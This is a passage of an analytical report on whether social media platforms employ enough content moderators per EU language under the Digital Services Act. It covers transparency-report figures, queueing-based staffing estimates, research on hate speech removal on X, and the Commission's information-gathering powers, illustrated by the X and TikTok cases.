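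The same check can reveal plain errors. The Danish study's table lists 1,088 English readers among X's 1,059 moderators, which is impossible. In X's previous report, the experience table adds up to 1,329 people, 54 more than the stated workforce. Neither gap is large, but X should be able to explain both.

Staff shared between services appear in identical columns. Meta reports the same 7,704 people for Facebook and Instagram, so adding the two figures would count the team twice. Sharing can also make the number of moderators per user look too high. With 25 Danish speakers, each service appears to have about six moderators per million Danish users. Divided by the combined users of both services, the figure is about three, the same as YouTube's, although this counts the many people who use both services twice.

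Global teams are the hardest to correct for. Article 42 requires staff figures for the service offered in the EU, but X writes that its moderators "are not specifically designated to only work on EU matters". Dividing X's 64.8 million logged-in EU users by its 1,059 moderators gives about 61,000 users per moderator. Social Media Today's *Does X now have a lot fewer moderators than other apps* instead divided X's 550 million users worldwide by the earlier total of 1,849 moderators and got 297,458, nearly five times as many. The second method is more accurate for a team that moderates posts from around the world.

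Meta's figures probably have the same problem. It lists 1,923 reviewers for Portuguese and 659 for German, although Germany has about eight times Portugal's population. The most likely explanation is that most of the Portuguese reviewers moderate posts from Brazil, and that many of the 2,961 Spanish reviewers moderate posts from Latin America. Meta has said that dedicated teams review EU content that needs a particular language, but its published counts don't separate those teams from the rest. The overlap can also involve a neighbouring country, as with TikTok's eight Croatian moderators, who also handled Serbian posts in 2024.

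The new template lists contractors in their own column, so readers can see how much of the work a platform has outsourced. External moderators may be as good as employees, but a platform can usually end a contract faster than it can dismiss its own staff. The Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati also warns that outsourcing makes it unclear who is responsible for judging content.

The published figures count people, and few platforms state whether those people work full time or a few hours a month. The 24 people YouTube reports for Danish could all review Danish full time, or they could mostly review English and open the Danish queue when it gets long. Only staff rosters and work logs would show which is true, and platforms don't publish them.

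### How networks divide moderators among languages

The most detailed research on how platforms divide moderators among languages is *Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms*, by Manuel Tonneau and colleagues. They collected the moderator counts that YouTube, Meta, TikTok, X, Snapchat and LinkedIn published between summer 2023 and autumn 2024, averaged them over the period, and treated any EU language missing from a report as having no moderators.

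The researchers then estimated how much people post in each language on two platforms, using 375 million tweets for X and a random sample of about 26,000 videos for YouTube. They identified the languages with software and adjusted its estimates using the judgements of native speakers. This let them compare the number of moderators per unit of content in each language with the number in English.

The simplest finding is that about 16 million EU users of X lived in countries where the platform had no moderator for the national language. About 8 million LinkedIn users and 7 million Snapchat users were in the same position on those platforms. In the countries affected, these languages made up 31% of tweets on average, so the gap affected a good deal of conversation even though many people there also post in English.

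In the languages for which X had moderators, their number bore little relation to the volume of posts. X had about as many moderators for Italian as for Bulgarian, although Italian posts were 78 times as common. According to The Media Leader, Portuguese received 9% of English's allocation on X, and Arabic and Spanish 7% each. YouTube's allocation was more even, with proportionally more moderators for most other European languages than for English, though fewer for Spanish and Portuguese. Languages spoken mainly in poorer regions received on average 55% of English's allocation on YouTube and 7.5% on X.

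The finding that some languages have no moderators is firmer than the ratios, because it relies only on a report listing no moderators for a language and a count of users by country. The ratios depend on more assumptions. They use tweets from a single day in September 2022, before Musk bought the company, and X's users have changed since. They also use English as the baseline, so if many of X's moderators listed under English also review translated posts or spam in other languages, the ratios overstate the gap between English and those languages.

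The number of posts in a language also doesn't show how much moderation it needs, because two languages with equal numbers of posts can differ greatly in how many of those posts are threats or fraud. Tonneau and colleagues recognise this and want platforms to publish the volume of content in each language, how much of it is harmful, and how much work their moderators can handle. The DSA requires none of these figures. The Danish study also points out that platforms report notices and moderation decisions only for the EU as a whole, so outsiders cannot compare the number of Danish speakers on a team with the number of Danish notices it receives.

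### The Commission's workshop of December 2026

On 2 December 2026 the Commission met very large platforms, search engines and national coordinators to discuss the transparency reports and the Transparency Database, where platforms file their statements of reasons. According to the European Commission's *Workshop on transparency obligations for content moderation under the Digital Services Act*, participants discussed the format of the reports, the labels platforms use for types of violation, the quality of the data, and inconsistencies in how platforms apply the two systems. They said they were committed to publishing the most accurate data possible.

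The Commission announced no deadlines, and in its account it names no platform and gives no example of a faulty figure. It mentions moderators only when describing what the reports contain. Much of the discussion seems to have concerned data on moderation decisions, which researchers have criticised more than the staff counts. Better labels would help people study removals, but they would not show how many hours YouTube's Danish-language moderators work or how many of Meta's Portuguese-language moderators handle content from Portugal.

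Some of the problems with the staff figures could be fixed without a new law. The Commission could amend its reporting template to include full-time equivalents, or the number of moderators who work mainly on EU content. It could also ask X why the company listed more English readers than moderators. The next reports, for July to December 2026, are due by the end of February 2027.

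## Calculating how many moderators are enough

Judging whether 43 German-language moderators are too few for X requires an estimate of their workload. The DSA gives no method for this. Call centres have calculated how many staff they need for decades, and their arithmetic fits moderation fairly well.

### The basic formula

A rough estimate needs only three figures:

moderators = items to review × minutes per item ÷ productive minutes per moderator

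Suppose a platform receives 400,000 notices in six months and a moderator needs five minutes to decide each one. The work comes to 2 million minutes, or about 33,300 hours. A moderator who spends 30 hours a week reviewing notices works 780 hours over 26 weeks, so the platform needs about 43 people.

The minutes per item are the easiest figure to dispute. Moderators at the largest platforms each handle 600 to 800 items a day, according to a 2020 report on the industry cited in *The effectiveness of moderating harmful online content* (Schneider and Rizoiu, 2023). Over an eight-hour day, that is 36 to 48 seconds per item. At 45 seconds, the 400,000 notices would occupy six or seven people instead of 43. That pace may be adequate for spotting nudity, but it seems far too fast for a notice that requires someone to read a conversation and compare it with a national criminal code.

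The number of items can also differ from the number of notices. Makhijani, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *QUEST*, describe the review system at Facebook, where they worked. Every user report and every post that software flags creates a job, so two people who report the same post create two jobs. A report about a page can also create separate jobs for many posts on it. Complaints add work too. If 20,000 of the 400,000 decisions led to complaints that each took 15 minutes to handle, the platform would need another six or seven people.

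Productive time is shorter than paid time. Facebook estimated the difference partly from periods when a reviewer's mouse and keyboard were idle. The 30 hours in the example leave about ten hours of a 40-hour week for breaks, training, holidays and sickness, averaged over the year.

### Covering every language at every hour

The formula counts all 400,000 notices together, as if any moderator could handle any of them, but a moderator who reads only German cannot review notices in Estonian. Keeping one Estonian reader on duty at all times means covering 168 hours a week, which takes 5.6 people at 30 productive hours each. Doing the same in all 24 official EU languages takes about 135 people, three times as many as the volume of notices requires.

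For most languages, the hours of cover determine the minimum number of moderators. The 5.6 people who fill one seat can decide about 52,000 notices in six months, or nearly 290 a day. If 1% of the notices in the example were in Estonian, they would be less than half a full-time job. If 20% were in German, they would be eight or nine full-time jobs, and one seat would not be enough. For each language, a sound estimate is the higher of the number of people needed to cover the hours and the number needed to decide the notices.

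An Estonian-language moderator who handled only those notices would be idle more than 90% of the time. That person could also handle complaints, check posts that software has flagged, or review in a second language. Someone who reads both Danish and Swedish can cover both languages on a quiet night. A platform with many multilingual moderators could therefore manage with well under 135 people.

A platform could staff each language for one eight-hour shift a day, seven days a week. Those 56 hours a week take just under two people per language and about 45 in all. A notice that arrives as the shift ends waits 16 hours for the next one, so the team can still meet the 24-hour benchmark in recital 87. A Monday-to-Friday shift cannot, because a notice sent on Friday evening waits until Monday. In its first test of the hate speech code, the European Commission checked whether platforms reviewed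 at least half of the monitoring organisations' notices within 24 hours. A daily shift would normally be enough for that. Meta's three Estonian readers could cover a daily shift if they all work full time and mostly on Estonian.

### Waiting times near full capacity

A team whose capacity only just matches its average workload will have long queues, because notices don't arrive evenly. Some hours bring twice the average, and moderators cannot use the time they lost in a quiet hour to clear the next busy one. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, has a standard formula for the delay, called Erlang C. Technion's *QED (QD, ED) Queues*, a university lecture on staffing call centres, sets it out in two parts. One is the probability that a new arrival has to wait at all. The other is the average wait of those who do:

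average wait = minutes per item ÷ (number of seats × share of time a seat is free)

As the free share approaches zero, the wait grows without limit. In the example, 400,000 notices in six months is about 92 an hour, enough to keep 7.6 seats busy day and night. The table gives the Erlang C results, including the notices that do not wait, for a team in which everyone can handle every notice.

| Seats filled around the clock | People | Share of time busy | Average wait |
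|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 39 | Overloaded | Grows without limit |
| 8 | 45 | 95% | 12 minutes |
| 9 | 50 | 85% | 2 minutes |
| 10 | 56 | 76% | Under 1 minute |

With seven seats, the team falls behind by about 180 notices a day. After a month the backlog is about 5,500, and a new notice waits almost three days. The Technion lecture has a larger example of the same effect. When 101 agents handle 1,000 six-minute calls an hour, the average wait is a little over five minutes, but with 100 agents the queue "explodes".

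Makhijani and colleagues simulated a similar change at Facebook, in which reviewers in Texas would take over an extra queue. The workload would rise about 3%, from 1,601 hours to 1,653, while reviewer time stayed at 1,660 hours. Reviewers would be busy 99.6% of the time, up from 96.4%, and the average time from arrival to decision would rise about sevenfold, from 189 seconds to 1,343.

These waits are still only minutes long. A platform that takes days to answer a notice probably has a backlog, which a surge in notices can cause. If notices rose by half for one week before an election, the eight-seat team would end the week with almost 7,000 unanswered. With only 5% of its time to spare, it would need about two months to clear them. A nine-seat team would clear its backlog in less than two weeks. The five extra people needed to staff the ninth seat would therefore greatly speed recovery from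 a surge, though they make little difference to the average wait in a normal month.

A backlog can also form when reviewers neglect a queue. Makhijani and colleagues warn that this can happen if the reviewers who could work on it also serve a higher-priority queue. Queues in small languages are vulnerable when their moderators also review English posts.

Dividing staff by language also means that more are needed, because a large team absorbs random peaks more easily than a small one. In the Technion lecture, a centre that receives 300 five-minute calls an hour needs 30 agents to keep the average wait to 15 seconds. A centre with four times the calls needs only 107 agents for the same wait, instead of four times 30, or 120. Twenty-four small language teams cannot cover for each other's peaks, so each needs proportionally more spare capacity.

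Erlang C greatly simplifies moderation work. In practice, arrivals change with the news and the time of day, handling times run from seconds to many minutes, and urgent posts are reviewed first. Facebook therefore replayed its past jobs and reviewers' schedules through a simulator to estimate in advance the effect of hiring people or losing those with a particular skill. Outsiders can use the formula to see whether a team is close to overload, but a platform with a simulator like Facebook's can estimate how many moderators it needs much more accurately.

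### Finding hate speech before anyone reports it

A platform cannot control how many notices it receives, but it can choose how many other posts its moderators review. Each post that software passes to them lengthens the queue, so *Learning to Defer in Congested Systems* (2024) bases the decision to pass a post on both how doubtful it is and how busy the reviewers are. In *Design and Scheduling of an AI-based Queueing System*, Lee, Namkoong and Zeng (2024) choose the amount of filtering and the number of staff together by weighing the costs of filtering, hiring and delay.

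This is a sensible way to run a platform, but it makes the formula a weaker test of whether there are enough moderators, because the platform can make a small team look sufficient by sending it less work. A proper test therefore also has to measure the violations that nobody reviewed, as *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) did for Twitter.

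The researchers sampled 540,000 tweets from all 375 million posted publicly in a 24-hour period that started on 21 September 2022. The sample covered eight languages and four countries where English dominates. Three native speakers labelled each tweet as hateful, offensive or neutral, using Twitter's hate speech policy. On average, 0.29% of tweets in a language were hateful. Across the eight languages, that meant about 225,000 hateful tweets a day, not counting retweets.

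Five months later, about 80% of the hateful tweets were still online. Twitter had removed less than 20%, since some users had deleted their own tweets. Tweets that called for violence were no more likely to be gone than other hateful tweets. Twitter could evidently remove content when it chose to. With other characteristics held equal, scam tweets were 29 percentage points more likely to disappear than neutral ones, and adult content was 17 points more likely, while hate speech was about as likely to disappear as neutral tweets.

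Musk bought the company about a month into those five months. The researchers attribute the result mainly to the earlier team, which had not removed even explicit calls for killing in the first weeks. The finding is about Twitter's own rules, so it does not show how many of the tweets were illegal in any EU country.

#### The triage simulation

Tonneau and colleagues then tested whether software or more moderators could have done better. Software did poorly on its own, and even GPT-5.1, the strongest model they tested, found most of the hateful tweets only by also flagging a great many harmless ones. Ranking tweets for people to review worked better. The 3.2% of tweets that the best older classifiers scored highest contained about half of the hateful ones, so people who start at the top of the list find far more hate than they would by reading at random.

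The simulation uses this kind of triage. Software ranks a day's tweets by how hateful they appear and by how many likes, replies and shares they received in the first ten minutes. Moderators then work down the list until their hours run out. Section S6 of the paper's supplement gives the assumptions. A moderator reviews 100 tweets an hour, or one every 36 seconds, for eight hours a day. Three moderators review each tweet independently, because even trained native speakers agreed only moderately on what was hateful. Each tweet therefore takes 108 seconds of staff time, and each moderator adds enough capacity for about 267 tweets a day. Another assumption is that 31% of X's moderators worked on hate speech, which was its share of the company's manual decisions in 2024.

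With the staff X reported in October 2023, the simulated moderators prevented 24.5% of exposure to hateful tweets, averaged over the six languages for which X gave figures. The researchers used early engagement as a proxy for exposure. Moderation worked fairly well in English, French and German, but there was almost no effective moderation in Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese. X has since cut its moderators by more than half, so the same calculation would probably give a lower figure today.

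For German, the paper estimates that a large reduction would take roughly 1,000 moderators. This is hard to reconcile with its estimate that preventing 80% of exposure to hate in German would cost about $21 million a year, which would pay for about 470 moderators at its German wage of $15.15 an hour. The two estimates may differ partly because they assume different levels of reduction, since the paper does not give a precise percentage for the 1,000.

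The paper's moderator counts also need converting before they can be compared with those in a transparency report. In the paper, a moderator is a position filled for eight hours a day, 365 days a year. At 30 productive hours a week, 470 such positions take about 880 people. X has far fewer moderators who read German, only 43, and they handle every kind of violation.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions about review. If one moderator instead of three checked each German tweet, the cost would fall from $21 million to $6.9 million. If that moderator also worked twice as fast, it would fall to $3.4 million, which would pay for about 80 positions. The researchers deliberately chose the expensive settings to estimate the most that a platform might need, so the 1,000 figure is the top of a very wide range.

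#### What the simulation leaves out

The data are four years old and cover one day of text on one network. Moderators take longer over video, and the mix of users on X has changed. The researchers found only 74 hateful tweets in a random sample of 30,000 German tweets, and their 95% confidence interval for the German cost runs from $8 million to $30 million.

The simulation also assumes that reviewers work at ideal speed and make perfect decisions, removing every hateful tweet that reaches them before it does further harm. It ranks tweets using engagement from their first ten minutes and measures success by that same engagement, so it counts reactions as prevented even though they happened before the ranking was made. Early engagement is a reasonable stand-in for later exposure, but a real team would prevent less than the simulated one.

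A model that put more of the hate at the top of the list would reduce the number of moderators required, perhaps by a lot. The simulated ranking used the best of the older classifiers because GPT-5.1 gave only yes-or-no answers, and stronger models have appeared since. Finding out how much a stronger model would change the estimate would require repeating the test.

Exposure is also an incomplete measure of harm. Two thirds of hateful tweets received no engagement in their first ten minutes, so a system that ranks by engagement will mostly skip them. That is reasonable for limiting how much hate people see, but a threat that only its target reads can still do serious harm. If the target sends a notice, Article 16 requires a proper decision no matter how few others saw the post.

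### Comparing the cost with the maximum fine

Tonneau and colleagues compared the cost of preventing 80% of exposure with the largest fines regulators could impose. The percentages in the table are shares of Twitter's 2021 revenue, which was $5.08 billion. Germany's NetzDG was still in force when users posted the tweets.

| Content reviewed, worldwide | Yearly cost | Law | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
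| German | $21 million | NetzDG | €50 million (about $52.5 million) |
| English | 1.3% of revenue | UK Online Safety Act | 10% of turnover |
| French and German | 0.8% of revenue | DSA | 6% of turnover |
| All eight languages | 7.9% of revenue | DSA | 6% of turnover |

The last row overstates the cost for the EU, because much of it comes from Arabic and Turkish, where the classifiers performed worst. The row for French and German covers only two of the EU's 24 official languages, but it also includes French tweets from outside Europe. All the costs cover only wages, not management, training or equipment. The researchers started from $20 an hour for English and adjusted it for local purchasing power.

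The researchers conclude that fines are already high enough to make moderation the rational choice, provided that regulators enforce the law. Moderating French and German costs 0.8% of revenue a year, which adds up to one maximum DSA fine every seven or eight years. A company that cared only about money would therefore hire the moderators only if it expected a maximum fine at least that often. Germany had a law with a maximum fine of €50 million, but Twitter still removed hateful content in German no more often than in languages without such a law. The researchers suggest that this may be because Germany's fines punished failures of reporting and procedure, not failures to remove content.

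The comparison is more persuasive as evidence on proportionality. Article 35 requires only reasonable measures, and a platform might argue that better German-language moderation would be too expensive. That argument is difficult for a company that had $5 billion in revenue, since the moderation would cost about $21 million a year even under the costliest assumptions. A much smaller network, or one that had to moderate video in every language, could make the argument more easily.

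### How much a fast response prevents

The number of moderators a platform needs depends on how quickly it has to act, which depends on how quickly its posts spread. Schneider and Rizoiu measure this speed by a post's half-life, the time it takes to directly prompt half of all the posts it ever will. They cite estimates of 24 minutes for Twitter, 105 minutes for Facebook, 20 hours for Instagram, 24 hours for LinkedIn and 8.8 days for YouTube.

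The model resembles those for infectious diseases. Each harmful post directly prompts further harmful posts, which prompt more. A tweet with the hashtag #climatescam typically prompted 0.75 others directly, so one post eventually leads to a total of 1 ÷ (1 − 0.75) = 4 posts, including itself. If moderators remove each of these posts 24 hours after it appears, each has time to prompt only about 0.65 others, and the total falls to about 2.8 posts, a reduction of 29%. For #americafirst, a hashtag in American political debates, each post typically prompted 0.44 others directly, and the reduction was 13%.

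Removing a post after a day still helps on a network with a half-life of minutes, because a few reactions keep arriving long afterwards and each can start a new branch. The benefit is greatest for the most contagious posts, so moderators have reason to review those first. For #americafirst, preventing even 20% of the harm would require removal within about two and a quarter hours.

Schneider and Rizoiu treat 24 hours as the DSA's deadline, but the law does not set one. They also chose the hashtags as examples of potentially problematic debate, and many of the tweets were presumably lawful. For estimating staff, the more serious problem is that they measure time from when a post appears, while a platform's response time starts when it receives a notice.

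*Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure* (Truong, Kim and colleagues, 2025) measures the time from posting to removal for content that platforms reported as illegal in 2024. The average was about 6 days at TikTok, 31 at Facebook, 87 at Instagram, 136 at Snapchat and 286 at YouTube. Copyright cases dominate the YouTube figure, and its average for hate speech was 12 days. Most platforms report a median of less than 24 hours between a notice and their response, so much of the delay seems to come before anyone has reported the post. Adding moderators to handle notices would not shorten that part of the delay, but better detection and proactive review might.

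Estimates of how much fast removal helps vary with the method. Truong and colleagues simulated removal after an average of one day and found that it cut the number of people who saw illegal posts by about 60%, compared with Schneider and Rizoiu's 13% to 29%. One reason is that removal times in the Truong simulation vary around the average, so about a third of posts disappear within ten hours. Removal prevented nearly all of the spread when the average was below nine hours and almost none when it was above 46 days.

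Evidence from Facebook also suggests that late removal achieves little. *Understanding the (In)Effectiveness of Content Moderation* (Goldstein, Edelson and colleagues, 2023) found that posts there received 90% of their engagement within 30 hours. After the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, Facebook removed older posts almost a week late, which prevented less than 1% of their predicted engagement.

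These findings affect the choice between 135 people and 45. On X, a post that appears at night does most of its spreading before a small language's daily shift begins, so round-the-clock cover is valuable. On YouTube, only a small part of the same post's audience would have seen it by the next morning. Two Estonian reviewers might therefore be defensible at YouTube but too few at X. A platform can also gain time by showing a doubtful post to fewer people until a moderator has checked it, as Truong and colleagues suggest.

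### The case against counting heads

Schneider and Rizoiu infer from a short headcount that platforms have enough moderators for the DSA, although they note doubts about moderators' languages and knowledge of context. They count an estimated 15,000 moderators at Facebook, 10,000 at YouTube and 1,500 at Twitter, each dealing with 600 to 800 reports a day. Tonneau and colleagues take their review speed from the same 2020 report that Schneider and Rizoiu use, yet find that X's staff could prevent only a quarter of exposure to hate. The results differ mainly because Schneider and Rizoiu consider the capacity to answer reports, while Tonneau and colleagues consider the capacity to find hateful posts in each language, whether or not anyone has reported them.

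Headcounts also don't reflect moderators' skill. A moderator who knows Estonian politics may settle in two minutes a notice that would take a stranger ten, and may also get it right more often. Makhijani and colleagues point out that sending each post to the best-qualified reviewer tends to lengthen the wait, so a platform has to balance quality against speed. Using three reviewers per post, as in Tonneau's simulation, reduces individual errors but triples the staff needed. A platform with one reviewer per post looks more efficient in a transparency report but may be making more mistakes.

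Good tools reduce the number of moderators a platform needs in ways that outsiders cannot see. If better translation and a clearer display of the conversation cut the time per notice from five minutes to three, the platform in the example would need 26 moderators instead of 43, with no loss of quality. Tools can also fail in ways that ordinary accuracy scores don't measure. Lee and colleagues note that classifiers with the same predictive performance can lead to very different decisions in use, and recommend choosing a classifier based on the delays it causes.

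Outsourcing makes a headcount harder to interpret, because the contract's terms affect how moderators work. Paying per decision rewards haste, and setting only a time limit gives moderators a reason to close difficult cases early. The published headcount would be the same whatever the terms.

The work can also damage moderators' mental health, since some of them spend their days looking at violence and abuse. If a platform gives them five more hours a week for breaks and counselling, their productive time falls from 30 hours to 25, and the platform needs 51 moderators instead of 43. This would look like waste if judged by output per person. Hiring more moderators also exposes more people to the material, so a smaller team may be better where software can reliably recognise the worst of it, such as copies of known child abuse images.

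These are good reasons not to demand a particular total, but the count is still useful because even a skilled moderator with good tools needs some time for each decision. Anyone assessing whether a platform has enough moderators can reverse the formula to calculate the time available for each item. Ten moderators have 7,800 productive hours in six months, so if they have to decide 400,000 notices, they can spend 70 seconds on each. Even without knowing the ideal handling time, the assessor can ask how someone reads a thread and applies national law in 70 seconds. The platform may have a good answer, for example that half the notices are duplicates closed by software, and it should be able to prove it.

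The calculation should cover each language separately, using the platform's own figures for notices, handling times and hours on duty. The judge can then compare the result with how long notices in that language wait and how often a second qualified reviewer disagrees with the decision. A small team with short waits and few errors is probably adequate, even if it is below the estimate. If waits are long and the team is well below the estimate, the platform probably has too few moderators for that language. If the team is as large as the estimate and the results are still poor, hiring is unlikely to solve the problem, and the judge should look at training, instructions and the order in which moderators receive their work.

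## Getting the facts from a platform

Platforms do not publish figures for notices, handling times and moderators' hours in each language, so officials must get these from the company to calculate whether a team is large enough. Articles 67 to 72 of the DSA give the Commission several ways to do this, which it may use before it opens formal proceedings. Until then, the coordinator in the company's home state can also demand information and inspect premises, under powers quoted in legalblog.ie's *Digital Services Enforcement*. Other coordinators can send the Commission a reasoned request to assess a suspected breach.

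The table is based on the text of the act from the Council of the European Union and lists the tools in the order a case handler would normally try them. Percentages are shares of worldwide annual turnover, except for daily penalties, which are shares of average daily turnover.

| Tool | Who can use it | Deadline | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informal dialogue | Any authority | None | None specific |
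| Simple information request | Commission | Set in the request | 1% for a wrong, incomplete or misleading answer; nothing for silence |
| Information request by decision | Commission | Set in the decision | 1% for a wrong answer or silence; 5% a day until the platform answers |
| Retention order | Commission | Period set in the order | 1% |
| Interview | Commission | None; the person must consent | None specific |
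| Inspection | Commission | Start date set in the decision | 1% for refusing or for leaving a wrong answer uncorrected; 5% a day for refusing |
| Access to databases and algorithms (Article 72) | Commission | "Timely" | 1% |
| Data needed to check compliance (Article 40) | Commission or home coordinator | Set in the request | 6% |
| Independent audit (Article 37) | An auditor the platform hires | At least once a year | 6% if the platform obstructs it |
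| Researchers' access (Article 40) | Vetted researchers, through the home coordinator | Set in the request | 6% |

### Informal answers and TikTok's Romanian-speaking moderators

A phone call or meeting is the fastest way to clear up an ambiguity, such as whether a staff count includes part-timers. Very large platforms must have compliance officers who are independent of the operational side. Their tasks include cooperating with the Commission and the home coordinator, so they are the natural people to ask. But a platform has no deadline for answering informally and faces no specific fine for a wrong answer, so informal questions are better for checking definitions than for establishing facts the company may later dispute.

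Informal answers from a platform can leave questions open, as TikTok's account of its Romanian-speaking moderators shows. On 3 December 2024, shortly after the first round of Romania's presidential election, two TikTok representatives appeared before members of the European Parliament. One of them, Greer, said TikTok had deployed 95 Romanian-language moderators, according to the Los Angeles Times' *TikTok defends handling of Romania election content in grilling by EU lawmakers* (2024). TikTok claimed no other platform had as many, Euronews reported. Dirk Gotink, a Dutch member, questioned what these moderators had been doing during the election.

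At 30 productive hours a week, 95 people can keep about 17 on duty around the clock, if they all work full time and only on Romanian. That is a large team compared with TikTok's four Estonian speakers. However, the main allegation was about activity that moderators are badly placed to see. Romanian authorities had sent the Commission classified documents describing massive disinformation campaigns, amplified partly by networks of bots, according to DailyBusiness.ro's *Comisia Europeană anchetează TikTok în contextul alegerilor din România* (2026). A moderator can judge whether one video breaks a rule, but cannot tell from the video alone that thousands of fake accounts are promoting it. More Romanian speakers would have been more useful for finding political advertising, which TikTok bans and which these moderators also looked for.

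Parliament does not enforce the DSA, so a wrong figure at the hearing would not have led to a fine under the act. The Commission had also sent TikTok questions, due by 13 December, after a request from Romania's audiovisual regulator. Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of the election on 6 December, as Albert (2024) describes in *TikTok and the Romanian elections*. On 17 December the Commission opened formal proceedings over whether TikTok failed to "assess and mitigate systemic risks" to elections, according to Fortune's *EU says it has ‘serious indications’ Russia used TikTok* (2024).

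TikTok had also told the Romanian authorities in writing that it had found no covert influence operation on its platform in the preceding "several weeks". In April 2025 it reported that during 2024 it had removed six covert networks aimed at Romanian audiences. Both statements can be true, because the first covered only a short period, but anyone relying on it would have badly underestimated the problem.

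Romania Insider's *TikTok established task force on presidential elections in Romania, EU Commissioner said* (2025) reported that Virkkunen told a parliamentary committee TikTok had then improved its detection and labelling for the rerun of the election. A Romanian member of the European Parliament later put the company's team for the elections at 120 experts, according to Romania Insider's *European Commission still investigating TikTok’s interference in Romania’s cancelled 2024 elections* (2026). It is unclear how many of the 120 were moderators, so the figure doesn't show that TikTok added 25 moderators to the original 95.

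The case was still open on 8 October 2026, when Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said officials were asking TikTok for a large amount of information and evidence. Nearly two years after the election, the Commission had not said publicly whether 95 moderators were enough.

### Information requests

Article 67 lets the Commission send a platform a simple request for information or adopt a decision requiring an answer. The Commission cannot fine a platform for ignoring a simple request, but it can impose a fine of up to 1% of annual turnover for a misleading reply, or about $51 million for a company with Twitter's 2021 revenue of $5.08 billion. If the Commission adopts a decision, it can also fine the platform for not replying and impose a daily penalty, which for the same company could reach about $700,000 a day. The platform can challenge a decision before the EU's Court of Justice.

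A simple request is usually the better first step, because a platform can already be fined for giving a false figure in reply. A decision makes sense after a missed deadline or a partial reply, or when the answer is needed before a fixed date such as an election.

The Commission can also question other businesses that may know about a suspected breach, including auditors. For staffing, the most useful are the contractors that employ moderators, because the Commission can check the platform's account of hours worked against their timesheets and invoices. A company's lawyers may answer on its behalf, but the company remains responsible for what they write.

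A platform's replies are strongest when officials can compare them with evidence from other sources. *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), announced by the European Commission on 3 December, concerns scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. The Commission relied on Meta's replies to information requests, public evidence, and complaints received from the Irish, Czech and Austrian coordinators. Among other remedies, it suggested that Meta give adequate training and resources to the people who review those advertisements.

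### The May 2024 request to X

The Commission had already sent X a formal information request in October 2023, asking about terrorist and violent content and hate speech (European Commission, *The Commission sends request for information to X*, 2023). The proceedings that followed in December covered how X handled notices, "considering X’s content moderation resources", according to SCL's *European Commission opens formal proceedings against X under the Digital Services Act*. Staffing was therefore part of the case before X published the figures that prompted the next request.

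According to the European Commission's *Commission requests information from X on decreasing content moderation resources* (2024), X's transparency report of March 2024 showed that it had cut its moderators by almost 20% since October 2023 and reduced its coverage from 11 EU languages to 7. On 8 May the Commission announced that it had asked X to explain these figures.

The first figure is right, since X's total fell from 2,294 to 1,849, or 19.4%. The second, a drop from 11 to 7 EU languages, is harder to confirm. The Danish comparison of eight networks' reports lists nine EU languages for X in both 2023 and late 2025. The difference may come from corrected reports or from how each side counted a language, and the Commission did not list the languages. The drop should therefore be attributed to the Commission.

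The Commission asked X for "detailed information and internal documents" on its moderation resources. It also asked for more detail on how X had assessed and reduced the risks that generative AI would harm elections or fundamental rights, or be used to spread illegal content. X had nine days, until 17 May, to answer on these subjects, and until 27 May to answer questions on other parts of the case. The Commission probably set the short deadline because of the European Parliament elections in early June. This was a simple request, so X could be fined for a misleading answer but not for failing to answer.

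The Commission announced no result from the request. It does not have to publish replies, and its officials are bound by professional secrecy. The proceedings on notices and systemic risks were still open at the end of August 2025, according to BDO's audit in *X’s Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025). In December 2025 the Commission fined X for breaching transparency duties, while the investigation into its handling of systemic risks continued. By then X had cut its moderators by another 43% from the figure that prompted the request, to 1,059. The request did not persuade X to rebuild its team, though it may have given the Commission useful evidence.

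### Orders to keep documents, interviews and inspections

A retention order bars a company from deleting evidence that officials have not yet requested. In January 2025 the Commission ordered X to preserve information about changes to its recommender system until the end of that year, according to JURIST's *European Commission requests information from X under the Digital Services Act* (2025). An order on staffing could cover rosters, logs of moderators' queues and rejected hiring requests. Such an order is most useful just after a platform announces layoffs or ends a moderation contract, when departing managers may take their knowledge with them and a contractor may delete its files.

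When the Commission orders a company to preserve documents, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2023/1201* (2023) lets it decide what the company must keep and for how long, and extend that period. The Commission can fine a company 1% of its turnover for breaking the order, but Article 76 of the Digital Services Act does not allow daily penalties for this. The order only preserves the documents, so the Commission must still obtain them.

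Interviews help officials work out which documents to ask for. The Commission may interview and record anyone who agrees, including former moderators. A former team leader can give the name of each queue and explain who covered nights and which internal report tracked delays. There is no specific fine for a wrong answer, and people who have lost their jobs may have a grievance, so officials should use what they learn to write a precise information request.

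An inspection is justified when replies contradict each other or officials suspect that the company is withholding records. Inspectors may enter the premises of the platform or a moderation contractor, copy records, seal rooms and question staff. If the company resists an inspection ordered by decision, the member state must help the inspectors, with police if necessary and with a judge's authorisation where national law requires it.

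Inspectors can get answers that lawyers have not prepared. If an employee not authorised to speak for the company answers a question, the company may send a correction within a time limit, but the original answer stays in the file with it. In a staffing case, a shift manager's first account of who moderates Estonian-language posts at night could reveal more than a later written description.

### Access to databases and software

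Some disputes are about how a figure was calculated, such as how long Danish notices waited or how many moderators worked only on EU posts. In these cases, the Commission can order access to the platform's databases under Article 72 and run its own queries. It may specify the technical interface, including real-time access. It may also appoint outside experts, after checking whether they share ownership with the platform or had contracts with it in the previous 24 months.

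The Commission or the home coordinator can also use Article 40 to obtain data needed to check compliance and to make a platform explain how its algorithms work and how it tested them. This is the right tool when software decides which posts reach moderators, because a staff roster cannot show whether a queue is short only because the software sends it few posts.

Database access takes technical staff and time, which is excessive if a regulator only needs to know whether a platform employs an Estonian speaker. The regulator can find that out in a week with an information request.

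### What the yearly audits say about staff

The yearly independent audits seem to be a quicker way to get the facts, because auditors have access to a platform's data and premises. Their conclusions are "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". If a conclusion is anything other than "positive", the auditor recommends changes, and the platform has one month to adopt a report explaining how it will make them or why it won't.

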